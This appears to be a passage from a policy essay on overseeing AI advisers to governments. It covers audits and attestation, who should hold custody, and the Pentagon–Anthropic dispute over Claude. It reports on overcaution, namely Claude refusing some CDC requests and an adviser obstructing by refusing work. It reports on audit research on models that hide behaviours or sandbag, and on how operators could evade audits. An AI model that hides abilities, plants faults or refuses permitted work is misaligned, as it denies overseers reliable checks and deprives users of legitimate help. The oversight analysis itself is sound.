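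Studying what a model writes sometimes reveals hidden behaviour more often than examining its internal calculations. Across the 56 models in *AuditBench*, the investigator found the hidden behaviour in 35.5 per cent of runs using ordinary chats. The most successful tool, which had another model write many fragments of text for the suspect model to continue, raised this to 58 per cent. Methods that examined internal calculations did worse than this tool. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the models. Averaged across tools, the success rate ranged from 51 per cent for the easiest type of training to 22 per cent for the hardest.

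Deliberate concealment can defeat auditors even when they have a trusted model for comparison. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran an exercise at the UK AI Security Institute in which auditors had to identify which of five models were hiding their abilities. They judged one of the five correctly, and two after they were allowed to train the models further. Anthropic's researcher did much better in January 2026, but those saboteurs did not try to hide. In all these experiments, someone had implanted the behaviour on purpose. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that this may make it easier to find than a bias that arose gradually in ordinary training. An adviser that is too agreeable would most likely have become so through ordinary training.

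### Why audits and attestation need each other

An audit describes only the system that answered the auditors' questions. Zhang and colleagues point out that an endpoint that passes in one period may behave differently in the next. A dishonest operator might also recognise test questions and answer them with the genuine model, or alter only a few answers at random. Auditors can ask more questions, but they can never cover every briefing.

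Attestation can show that an adviser's configuration has not changed since the audit, but not how often the adviser objects. A custodian could therefore prove every day that the configuration was unchanged while running an adviser that agrees with everything.

Schnabl and colleagues run audits inside a trusted execution environment, which produces one signed record of the model, the test and the score. It would be detected if the developer replaced the model after the test or the auditor swapped in easier questions. A user who later receives a bad answer can take the receipt for that answer to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

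A custodian could extend this from the model to the adviser's whole configuration. The key service would then release the key to the weights only if the configuration had a recent audit. If the minister's office wanted to add its line about settled decisions, the auditors would first run the scenarios with and without it and publish both objection rates with the proposed change. The audit office would know before the line took effect that it removed, say, 11 of 12 warnings about approved projects.

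An audit from March would still be informative in June if the attested configuration were the same, but only about the parts that the hardware measures. Auditors could spend less time checking the model's identity and more on news sites, newly added documents and the wording of the office's questions, all of which can change without altering the weights or the system prompt. They should still test the model's identity occasionally, because if the hardware confirmed the approved model while the answers clearly came from another, there would be a problem with either the approved list or the chip maker's keys.

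## Who should be the custodian: proposals from Congress to the courts

Attestation and audits both depend on a list of approved configurations, so whoever controls that list largely controls the adviser. The two closest proposals for who should control it come from the United States and concern oversight of the AI that federal departments use. Neither would have the overseer host an adviser, but both address the similar problem of how to check AI systems when the people using them have power over the people checking them.

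### Two proposals for Congress

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* calls for an evaluator outside the executive branch. A secret loyalty is a trained tendency to favour a particular person or organisation whenever the chance arises. The Foundation, a US policy organisation, expects federal agencies to look hard for loyalties to a company or a foreign state, but they have no incentive to look for loyalties to the executive branch itself. The executive also has a great deal of leverage over AI developers because it awards their government contracts, decides on export licences for chips and enforces antitrust law. A developer may therefore try to guess what the government wants without being asked.

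The Foundation wants Congress to put the evaluator in the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government on Congress's behalf, or in a new body with similar protection. The evaluator would have legal authority to test models made for government and the commercial models that officials use. It would report to Congress and publish what it could. It would need more access to the models than chatting with them provides. In Anthropic's 2025 exercise, in which teams tried to find a model's concealed objective, the team that failed could only question the model, while the successful teams had its weights and training data.

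The Foundation argues that developers might welcome such an evaluator because they could tell an official who wanted a hidden instruction that the evaluator would find it. That reply is only as convincing as the evaluator's record of finding them, and auditors still miss many hidden behaviours.

O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, proposes that Congress approve certain government uses of AI before they begin. Congress would name "Protected Use Cases", such as criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments, and ban AI from them by default. To use AI there, the president would submit a proposal describing the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and purposes, and the changes that officials may make later. Congress would negotiate over the proposal and then pass an ordinary law allowing that one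 deployment. Narrow AI systems and testing would have approval in advance. Officials who deliberately broke the ban, and suppliers who helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

O'Keefe's reason is that human staff restrain a president. Soldiers and civil servants have their own views, must obey the law and can go to prison for breaking it, whereas a department could build AI that simply follows orders. If a few systems did most of a department's work, their design would matter as much as the choice of its head, whom the Senate already has to confirm.

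Congress would need its own experts for this, so O'Keefe proposes a Congressional AI Research Office (CAIRO). It would have separate staff for the majority and minority parties, some shared non-partisan staff, people with security clearances, and secure computers for examining classified systems. O'Keefe concedes that Congress is gridlocked and unpopular, and that the procedure could slow the government down, but thinks automating the executive without closer oversight would be worse.

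An adviser on railway projects would probably fall outside the Protected Use Cases, and a legislature could not pass a law for every change to a system prompt. The Foundation's evaluator could still run the divergence audits, and a law like O'Keefe's could specify the adviser's purpose and who may change what, but somebody else would have to run the machines and hold the keys.

### A testing centre close to the White House

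The US government already has a body with some of the necessary skills. The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a division of the Commerce Department, tests advanced AI models for safety and capabilities. In November 2026 the Associated Press, in a story ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), reported that officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials, who spoke anonymously to protect current staff.

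The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and answer to its science director and its cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. They may be right, and neither report shows that anyone altered a test result. But if a custodian's reporting line can change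 informally, outsiders may learn of it only from anonymous sources. A law creating a custodian should therefore fix its reporting line and require it to keep publishing.

### Comparing the candidates

The table gives a rough assessment of six possible custodians. The details would vary between countries.

| Candidate | Appointment and removal | Funding | Clearance for secrets | Technical skill | Control of machines | Main source of pressure |
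|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its owners and board | Sales, perhaps to the principal | Some cleared staff | Highest | Strong, often through a cloud company | Contracts, licences, its own interests |
| Executive agency | The principal or a colleague | Government budget | Good | Can be high | Good | Direct orders |
| Audit office | The legislature, often with the executive | The legislature | Good for some staff | Moderate | Would probably rent | Partisan appointments, budget cuts |
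| Court | Judges with long or lifelong terms | The legislature | Case by case | Low | None | Little, but it acts slowly |
| Non-profit | Its own board | Donors and fees | Usually none | Varies | Would rent | Donors, loss of access |
| Foreign or international body | Member states | Member states | Very difficult | Varies | Needs the host country's consent | Member states' interests |

#### Appointment and removal

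On paper, GAO is hard for a president to control. Its head, the comptroller general, serves a single 15-year term. According to CREW's *The changing of GAO's guard*, only Congress can remove the comptroller general, by impeachment or by a joint resolution for cause, and the president cannot choose an acting head. The president nominates the permanent head, but a commission of congressional leaders from both parties is supposed to recommend at least three people first.

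*Bipartisan process for picking GAO chief breaks down* (Krawzak, 2026) reported that Republican leaders skipped the commission in 2026. President Trump chose Eric Ueland, a deputy director of the White House budget office. Ueland's boss there, Russell Vought, has said that GAO "shouldn't exist". Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee that handles the nomination, replied to critics that Democrats had known about the vacancy for months and that the two parties had also sent separate lists the last time. That is true, but that time the commission had interviewed about 20 candidates over two years. In 1998 President Clinton chose David Walker, who was on the Republicans' list, the Democrats' list and Clinton's own.

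Ueland told senators "I'm not here as a plant" (Heckman and Newhouse, 2026, *'I'm not here as a plant.' Trump's GAO pick vows to oversee*). By 1 December the committee had advanced the nomination, but Senator Thom Tillis was reported to be keeping it out of a group vote (Heckman, 2026, *Trump's GAO pick advanced by committee as Senate tees up year-end confirmation*). Ueland may prove independent, since a 15-year term would long outlast this presidency. But strong protection against dismissal is less useful when the principal chooses the person it protects, and it can keep a bad choice in office for 15 years. The Architect of the Capitol, who looks after Congress's buildings, is a better model because a bipartisan commission of Congress has made that appointment without the president since 2023.

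A custodian in the executive branch would be easier to dismiss. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may fire members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause, even though a statute forbade it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably fire members of dozens of similar agencies at will. The Court said that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress against private parties. The ruling might not apply to a custodian that only ran the president's adviser, since it would regulate nobody, but the Court did not fully define executive power.

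Putting the custodian in GAO creates the opposite legal problem. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that the comptroller general may not exercise executive powers, because Congress can remove the comptroller general from office. A president who disliked the adviser could argue that running the executive's own software is an executive power. It would be much safer legally for GAO to test the adviser and report to Congress than to host it, which is another reason to divide the work.

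Judges have the strongest protection, but courts decide disputes brought to them and are badly suited to approving software at short notice. A court could instead appoint the custodian. The US Constitution lets Congress give courts the power to appoint certain lower-ranking officers, although the Congressional Research Service notes that *Slaughter* leaves open whether the president could remove them directly.

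Courts can also keep an official in post during a dispute. In 2025 Trump tried to fire the Register of Copyrights, who advises Congress, a day after she issued a report he allegedly disagreed with. A federal appeals court let her stay while her case continued. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided on the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court left a Federal Reserve governor in office. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the grounds as narrow. The Court relied partly on the country's tradition of protecting its central bank, and a new custodian would have no such tradition to rely on.

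#### Funding

A principal who cannot dismiss the custodian may still persuade the legislature to cut the custodian's budget. Roll Call reported that a House committee voted 34 to 28, along party lines, to give GAO $611.9 million for the 2027 fiscal year, a quarter less than in 2026. The same bill would bar GAO from suing the president under the law that limits the withholding of funds Congress has approved. Taxpayers for Common Sense calculated that the cut could reduce GAO's staff by more than 1,000. The committee vote does not make either measure law, and Congress dropped a similar restriction on lawsuits the year before, but the threat alone might make an audit office more cautious.

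A legislature could protect the custodian by funding it for several years at once, perhaps for the whole term of its head. The money could also come from a fixed fee on every department that uses the adviser, but a department that is free to stop using the adviser could also stop paying. A non-profit would not need money from the legislature or the departments, but its donors may have views on the policies the adviser covers, such as railways. It could still start immediately by testing the commercial models that officials already use, as the Foundation for American Innovation recommends.

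#### Skill and secrets

Developers have the most skill, and they already do some of a custodian's work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* states that the company keeps full control over its safety measures, runs its models in the cloud and involves its own security-cleared staff. Such a developer can refuse a customer's change, but it can also make its own changes, and the customer has to take its word that it has not.

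OpenAI's principles for national security work describe the company as "not the right institution to oversee government use of AI". Its *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026) instead sets out a plan to give public oversight bodies $5 million in training, technical support and product credits over a year. The company will also help them test tools for examining the records behind a decision made with AI, including what the system received, what it answered and which tools it used. The oversight bodies would keep the evidence and the findings, and the tools would work with other companies' models where feasible.

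An audit office that had never examined an AI system could learn a lot this way. But the $5 million is only a fortieth of the cut GAO faces, and an auditor who depends on OpenAI's credits may find it awkward to criticise OpenAI's models. The office should check some of the same records with another developer's model or by hand.

Secrecy is a smaller obstacle, since encryption can hide users' questions from the custodian. Some auditors would still need clearance to read real briefings, and O'Keefe's CAIRO would employ cleared staff for similar reasons. A non-profit could leave the real briefings to the audit office and use only invented scenarios.

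#### Machines and foreign custodians

Someone with physical possession of a server can undermine attestation, so the custodian also has to control who gets near it. This is easiest for an executive agency or a developer. An audit office or a non-profit would probably rent space in a data centre and hire guards, and would have to make sure the principal could not order the data centre to admit the principal's technicians.

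A foreign or international custodian would be the hardest for a minister to pressure, but few cabinets would send their questions abroad. A design for verifying agreements between rival states offers a partial solution. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes how the United States and China could check each other's AI data centres. Devices on the network cables record what the machines process. The owner keeps the records, and the other country receives only signed fingerprints of them. It can later pick records at random to be examined in a sealed environment that reveals only an agreed result, such as whether the approved model was running.

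If this design were applied to an adviser, the machines and the questions would stay in the minister's country while a foreign body held the fingerprints. Cankaya assumes that guards, cameras and inspections are still necessary, and suggests inspection teams of people from different backgrounds who watch each other. The design is meant to cost less than a tenth as much as the hardware it monitors. That may be possible for a large data centre, but the guards alone would cost more than the machines for a cabinet with two servers.

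Failed checks could also cause diplomatic trouble, because a mismatch could mean either that somebody cheated or that a memory chip made an error. Cankaya wants both sides to agree beforehand on how to investigate a mismatch. A domestic custodian needs such a procedure too, though a false accusation would do less damage.

### Sharing custody

Since every candidate has a serious weakness, a government could divide control among several. Suppose three custodians each hold a key, and a change to the adviser takes effect only if two of them approve it. Suppose also that each has a 20 per cent chance of *capture*, meaning that it does whatever the principal wants, and that these chances are independent. A harmful change then passes if exactly two are captured or all three are:

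3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.096 + 0.008 = 0.104

The risk falls from 20 per cent with a single custodian to 10.4 per cent. Requiring all three approvals would reduce it much further, but one captured custodian could then block any change the principal disliked, such as a correction restoring a missing warning.

| Approvals required | Chance that a harmful change can pass | Chance that capture can block a good change |
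|---|---|---|
| A single custodian's | 20% | 20% |
| Any one of three | 48.8% | 0.8% |
| Any two of three | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| All three | 0.8% | 48.8% |

The 20 per cent figure is invented, and nobody knows the real one. Sharing custody reduces the risk only if each custodian is more likely to be honest than captured. If each has a 60 per cent chance of being captured, requiring approval from two of three raises the risk to 64.8 per cent.

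Independence matters even more. If the minister appoints all three custodians and has a 20 per cent chance of installing loyalists, the three are captured together or not at all, and the risk is again 20 per cent, the same as with one custodian. In a milder case, each custodian still has a 20 per cent chance of capture, but half of that comes from an event that captures all three, such as one party winning control of every appointment. The risk is then about 13 per cent, so a good part of the benefit is lost.

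Three separate organisations can easily share such a weakness. If the United States chose CAISSI, GAO and an AI developer, CAISSI would answer to the president's officials, GAO might soon have a head from the president's budget office, and the developer would depend on the government for contracts and export licences. It would be better to have rivals choose the custodians. For example, the governing party could appoint one, the opposition another and a court the third. A variation on O'Keefe's plan for CAIRO would require approval from both majority and minority staff.

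Shared custody slows emergency repairs. Suppose a researcher reports a flaw that lets outsiders read the cabinet's questions, and the three custodians need one, four and nine hours to inspect the repair. The repair takes effect after four hours if two approvals are required, and after nine if all three are. Until then, the cabinet must either stop using the adviser or accept the risk.

Having three custodians makes it more likely that enough of them will be reachable. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unreachable that night, at least two will be available 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for a single custodian. All three will be available only 73 per cent of the time. These figures are too optimistic if a cyberattack or a public holiday affects everyone at once.

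The worst delays would come from disagreement. The Congressional Research Service notes that quorums and supermajority votes can keep one party from controlling an agency, but may stop the agency from acting quickly or at all. If an agency needs a quorum, the Senate could even disable it by refusing to confirm its members. Shared custody therefore needs deputies whom the principal does not choose. GAO has a useful rule that the departing comptroller general names the acting one. Acting heads ran the office for at least two years in each of the previous two vacancies.

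### Approving updates

The custodians cannot treat every change the same way. O'Keefe suggests that when Congress approves a system, it should allow some modifications, such as maintenance, a better user interface and stronger cybersecurity, and forbid others, such as adapting the system to riskier uses. An adviser's founding rules could make similar distinctions.

One custodian could approve an urgent security repair alone if a second confirmed it within three days. Without that confirmation, the adviser would return to the previous version or, if that version was unsafe, shut down. The exception is risky because a captured custodian could hide a harmful change in a repair. On processors that measure the operating system and the adviser's own software separately, the key service could let a single custodian change only the operating system. Some danger would remain because a malicious operating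 system can interfere with the programs that run on it, so even a repair that looks trivial needs the second custodian's inspection.

Changes to the system prompt, the filter or the permitted sources should need two approvals and an audit. A new model needs more preparation. The custodians could run it alongside the old one for a month, on the same invented scenarios, and publish how often each objected and how many planted errors each found. Suppose the old model objects to 62 per cent of flawed plans and the new one to 57 per cent, but the new one is much better at finding mistakes in cost forecasts. The custodians might reasonably accept the new model and ask for a prompt that makes it object to flawed plans more often.

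Any one custodian should be able to restore an earlier approved version that has no known flaw. The table shows that a one-of-three rule is normally dangerous, but here a captured custodian could at worst bring back an adviser that two custodians once accepted, and the others could reverse that the next day.

Refusing all updates would be a mistake because the adviser would become outdated. A model whose training ended in early 2026 would have learned that Congress could protect the members of many US commissions from dismissal, a rule the Supreme Court had upheld in 1935. Its training data would not include *Slaughter*, which overruled that decision in June. If a minister asked it how to set up an independent regulator, it might confidently recommend a structure that no longer worked. The custodians could add the ruling to the model's documents, but the model might not apply it to every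 relevant question, and nobody can add a document for every change in the world. The model's analysis will also fall behind that of newer models.

If approval of an adviser's model expired after, say, a year, the custodians would have to reconsider it. O'Keefe recommends such sunset clauses for particularly risky deployments. If the custodians had not agreed on a successor by the deadline, the old model could keep running with a notice above each answer that its approval had lapsed. If the model shut down instead, anyone who wanted to get rid of the adviser could do so by delaying the talks until the deadline.

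### Whether the custodian becomes the hidden power

A custodian strong enough to refuse the minister's line about settled decisions may be strong enough to add lines of its own, and unlike ministers, it doesn't answer to voters. A cabinet that read the adviser's briefings every morning might gradually adopt the custodian's views without noticing. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets a government check a model also lets it shape the model's behaviour. Its warning is about evaluators in the executive branch, but it applies equally to one in GAO.

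Giving the custodian less to decide is part of the answer. The rules could let the principal, the audit office or a committee of the legislature propose changes to the prompt, and allow the custodian only to accept or refuse them. A custodian that liked the adviser's present slant could still keep it by rejecting every correction, so each refusal should appear in the public log with the custodian's reasons, and the minister should be able to appeal to the legislature.

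Auditors can also check whether the adviser favours its custodian. They could write pairs of scenarios that differ in one respect. If the audit office is a custodian, for example, one plan could cut its budget by a quarter and the other could make the same cut at the statistics office. If the adviser objects much more often to the first plan, somebody should find out why. There may be a good reason, such as a difference in what the two offices do, so the auditors would need many pairs.

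Random checks discourage secret changes even if each check is unlikely to find one. Cankaya draws on a principle from cryptography that someone who needs to remain undetected will not cheat if the chance of exposure multiplied by the resulting loss exceeds the gain. If a monthly check has a 10 per cent chance of revealing a secret instruction, the chance of exposure over a year is 72 per cent (1 − 0.9¹²). A custodian that would lose its position if exposed has much more to fear from those odds than one that could blame a technician and carry on.

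Somebody still has to choose the model, decide which sources belong in the collection and define what counts as a serious risk, and those choices will favour some policies over others. The developer of an ordinary commercial chatbot makes many of the same choices but publishes few of them. A custodian's choices would at least be on record, and a minister could have officials argue against them.

The government also needs a way to replace the custodian if it turns out to be biased or incompetent. The legislature could do this by a vote that takes effect after six months, during which the old configuration stays in force. The delay would prevent a minister from replacing the custodian as soon as the adviser recommends against the railway.

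## The Pentagon and Claude: a principal rejects a supplier's limits

In 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began removing Claude from its systems because Anthropic would not permit two uses of the model. A custodian could face the same conflict, in which a government wants to control its AI and an outside party wants to keep some say over it. But Anthropic was an ordinary supplier with its own commercial interests, and the dispute was about what the military could do with Claude rather than whether Claude gave candid advice.

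### From the contract to the ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The military had its own version, Claude Gov, with looser terms than the commercial one. By January 2026 its terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of enforcing the limits, which existed only in the contract.

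In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions on Claude and allow "all lawful uses". The following January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered similar wording in all the department's AI contracts. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing laws were not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

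On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and said that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new terms. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile because together they implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it.

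Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also forbade companies that work with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The government later conceded that this order had no basis in statute. On 2 March Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei, wrote the memorandum that called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security. On the morning of 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. The formal notice reached Anthropic the same day.

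### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth used two laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. The table compares the two laws, based on the California court order and, for the Washington ruling, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

| | First designation | Second designation |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of the military code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
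| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system | "Manipulate" a product, for example to "deny" its function |
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result | Unlawful, 27 August 2026 | Upheld by 2 votes to 1, 25 September 2026 |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the first designation on 26 March, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. In August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She held that Section 3252 concerns covert sabotage and that a supplier that openly insists on contract terms is not a saboteur. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, violating the company's right to free speech. Michael's memorandum had listed Anthropic's "increasingly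 hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown.

Lin also faulted the procedure. Pentagon rules assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. A custodian's rules should prevent an official who wants a change to the adviser from certifying that the change is necessary.

The D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the second designation. It weighed financial harm to one company against the risk of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. They accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the 2018 law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" and so requires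 no bad motive.

The majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but it disagreed with her about the government's motive. It found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for the company's views on regulating AI.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because the 2018 law lists "manipulate" alongside words such as "sabotage", she concluded that it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive acts. She thought Congress did not intend it for a contractor that honestly enforces limits the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

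On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant it. He pointed out that in three major cases since 2018 the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. The second designation remains in force until a court decides otherwise.

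### Whether a supplier can impair its customer's work

The government's strongest argument, which holds even if Anthropic is not hostile, is that a military depends on whoever trains the models it builds into its operations. A supplier that objects to some of those operations can train the next version to refuse them, and the military may discover this when it most needs the model. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing operations to fail.

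The Pentagon could cite two incidents. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. Later, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, which press reports identified as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that this made him doubt whether Anthropic would keep its software running.

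Anthropic had an answer to both. The CDC had been using the commercial model, which has stricter safeguards, and Anthropic worked with the agency to solve the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in the operation.

In the California case, the government did not dispute the evidence about deployed models. Once Anthropic delivers a model to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors, Anthropic cannot open, alter or shut down the model, or read what users ask it. The model does not change by itself. To update it, Anthropic must train a new model that completely replaces the old one, and the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model before anyone uses it in operations.

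The government changed its argument. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from updates. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern", and that the danger was a future version that Anthropic had "poisoned".

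This narrower worry is harder to dismiss. The D.C. Circuit's majority observed that the Pentagon cannot use AI that stays "trapped in amber", so it will need new versions, and Anthropic shapes each one through training. A month earlier, Lin had noted that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version and had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault. The Pentagon could have cited research on audits, in which auditors often miss behaviour that a model's trainers have deliberately hidden.

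But the same worry applies to every supplier. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining complaint was that it could not trust Anthropic. Refusing a contract term is weak evidence of a plan to sabotage, since a supplier planning to tamper with its model would have good reason to accept every term to avoid attention. A customer who fears hidden changes should therefore check every supplier's models equally carefully, whether or not the supplier accepts its terms.

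### What attestation would have settled

Attestation could have addressed the Pentagon's original fear that Anthropic might secretly alter a model already in use. If the Pentagon's hardware had checked Claude's weights whenever the model started, it would have detected any alteration. Since Anthropic had no access to deployed models, the checks would presumably have found no changes. But Michael's memorandum relied heavily on this fear, and a record showing that the weights had not changed would have been much better evidence than either side's assurances.

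Attestation would help less with a new version. It would prove that the Pentagon was running the version it had tested, but it would not reveal a trained tendency to refuse certain orders.

A divergence audit could look for that tendency. Suppose the Pentagon gives the same 400 lawful military requests to the old and new versions. If the old version refuses 4 and the new one refuses 30, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the Pentagon can ask Anthropic what it changed before installing the new version. The audit would probably miss a refusal that appears only in a rare situation nobody thought to test.

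Neither method would have settled the dispute over the terms. Both sides knew what the two limits were, because they were written in the contract. They disagreed about whether a supplier should be able to set such limits. Greater openness might not have helped Anthropic in court either, since the D.C. Circuit majority thought it irrelevant whether the company acted in good faith.

In the rail example, the custodian could likewise use attestation to prove to the minister that it had not added its own opinions to the adviser's instructions, but the minister could still think the adviser should stop mentioning the cost of an approved railway.

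The ruling may also affect custodians directly. A private custodian that ran an adviser for the Pentagon would control the adviser's configuration and could refuse the Pentagon's changes. Under the majority's broad reading of "manipulate", the secretary might call that a supply chain risk, even if the custodian acted openly. The court did not consider such a case. A custodian whose powers come from a statute would be safer than one with only a contract.

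### How easily the government could leave

Neither ruling obliges the government to keep using Claude. Lin's injunction expressly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers by lawful means, and she wrote in August that it could choose any AI vendor it liked. She found that the government acted unlawfully when it went beyond choosing another vendor and punished the supplier.

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. If OpenAI runs and controls its models as it describes, it has more day-to-day control over them than Anthropic had over Claude, which Anthropic could not access after handing it over. Amodei, who had an obvious interest, called the safeguards in the OpenAI deal "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked.

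Civilian agencies quickly dropped Anthropic's models. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, removed them from its shared AI service, and the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately. The Treasury had removed them by the end of the following week. One company that used Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration switched to a competitor's model.

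Removing Claude took longer where it was built into other systems. The Pentagon allowed 180 days for its removal. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to drop Anthropic's products entirely (Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*).

Parts of the government also returned to Anthropic when it had something they wanted. In April, while Lin's injunction was in force, Anthropic offered its new Mythos model for defending computer networks. The National Security Agency and NASA were starting to deploy it, according to press reports cited in the California case, and White House officials discussed working with the company. A customer can easily leave a supplier whose product has close substitutes, but it may return if that supplier offers a model nobody else can match.

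A minister could drop an AI adviser on railways faster than the Pentagon could remove Claude, because any good chatbot can write a briefing. The custodian could try to keep the minister using the adviser by offering a better model than the alternatives, or the law could require the minister to consult it.

Henderson's warning about the next supplier applies here too. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures, if they stood, would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. A developer that has seen this may hesitate to resist a government on other matters, including how bluntly its models criticise official plans. Nothing in the case suggests that any developer has softened its models for this reason, but repeated divergence audits could show whether one does.

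### The democratic objection

The majority in Washington also made an argument about democracy. "In our Republic", it wrote, the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the competing risks (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Hegseth said more sharply that "unelected tech executives" would not determine the fate of the armed forces. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), a statement from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, objects to letting a supplier of critical AI keep control over lawful military uses.

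This objection is serious because voters can remove a government but not Anthropic's executives, and the company's terms would have ruled out uses that the law allowed. An elected minister could object in much the same way to an adviser run by a custodian. Ministers choose their own political staff and can tell them to drop a subject, so they could argue that they should also be able to configure their own software.

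The usual reply is that an adviser without a veto takes no authority away. Anthropic's terms prohibited certain uses of Claude, but the rail adviser can only warn. The minister loses only the ability to switch off the warnings unilaterally and in secret.

That is true of the decision itself, but the custodian still influences which risks the minister reads about first. An adviser can also gain a small veto by refusing to work, as Claude did at the CDC. If the rail adviser refused to draft the announcement of a project it had criticised, it would be obstructing the minister as well as advising them. The custodian could prevent this by adopting Forethought's rule that an adviser objects and then helps.

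An elected government includes its legislature as well as its ministers. The legislature can create the custodian by one statute and abolish it by another, and O'Keefe's proposal for Congress to approve sensitive uses of AI rests on the same authority. Section 3252 already works partly this way. It lets the secretary decide to exclude a supplier, but only after finding in writing that milder measures would not be enough, and it requires the secretary to explain to Congress which ones the Pentagon considered. Hegseth sent six identical notices without this explanation, which was one of the reasons Lin ruled against him.

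The democratic objection is strongest when a custodian can refuse a minister's change outright. A government could answer it by letting the minister overrule the refusal with a signed, public log entry giving reasons. The minister could then stop the adviser from warning about the railway, but parliament and the press would know who had stopped it, when and why.

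## Going around the adviser: Britain's 2022 budget and South Korea's president in 2026

A minister who cannot change an adviser's settings can still choose not to consult it. The British government bypassed a human adviser, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), in this way in September 2022. The OBR is a public body that forecasts the economy and the public finances, and since 2010 chancellors (Britain's finance ministers) had normally published its forecast with each budget. The law protected its independence, it had its own staff, and nobody tampered with its work.

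### A budget without a forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, chancellor under the new prime minister, Liz Truss, announced the largest package of tax cuts in half a century, which would cost about £45 billion a year by 2026–27. Cancelling a planned rise in corporation tax would cost nearly £19 billion a year, and reversing a rise in National Insurance, a tax on earnings, about £17 billion. The government had also promised help with energy bills, which would cost about £60 billion for the first six months.

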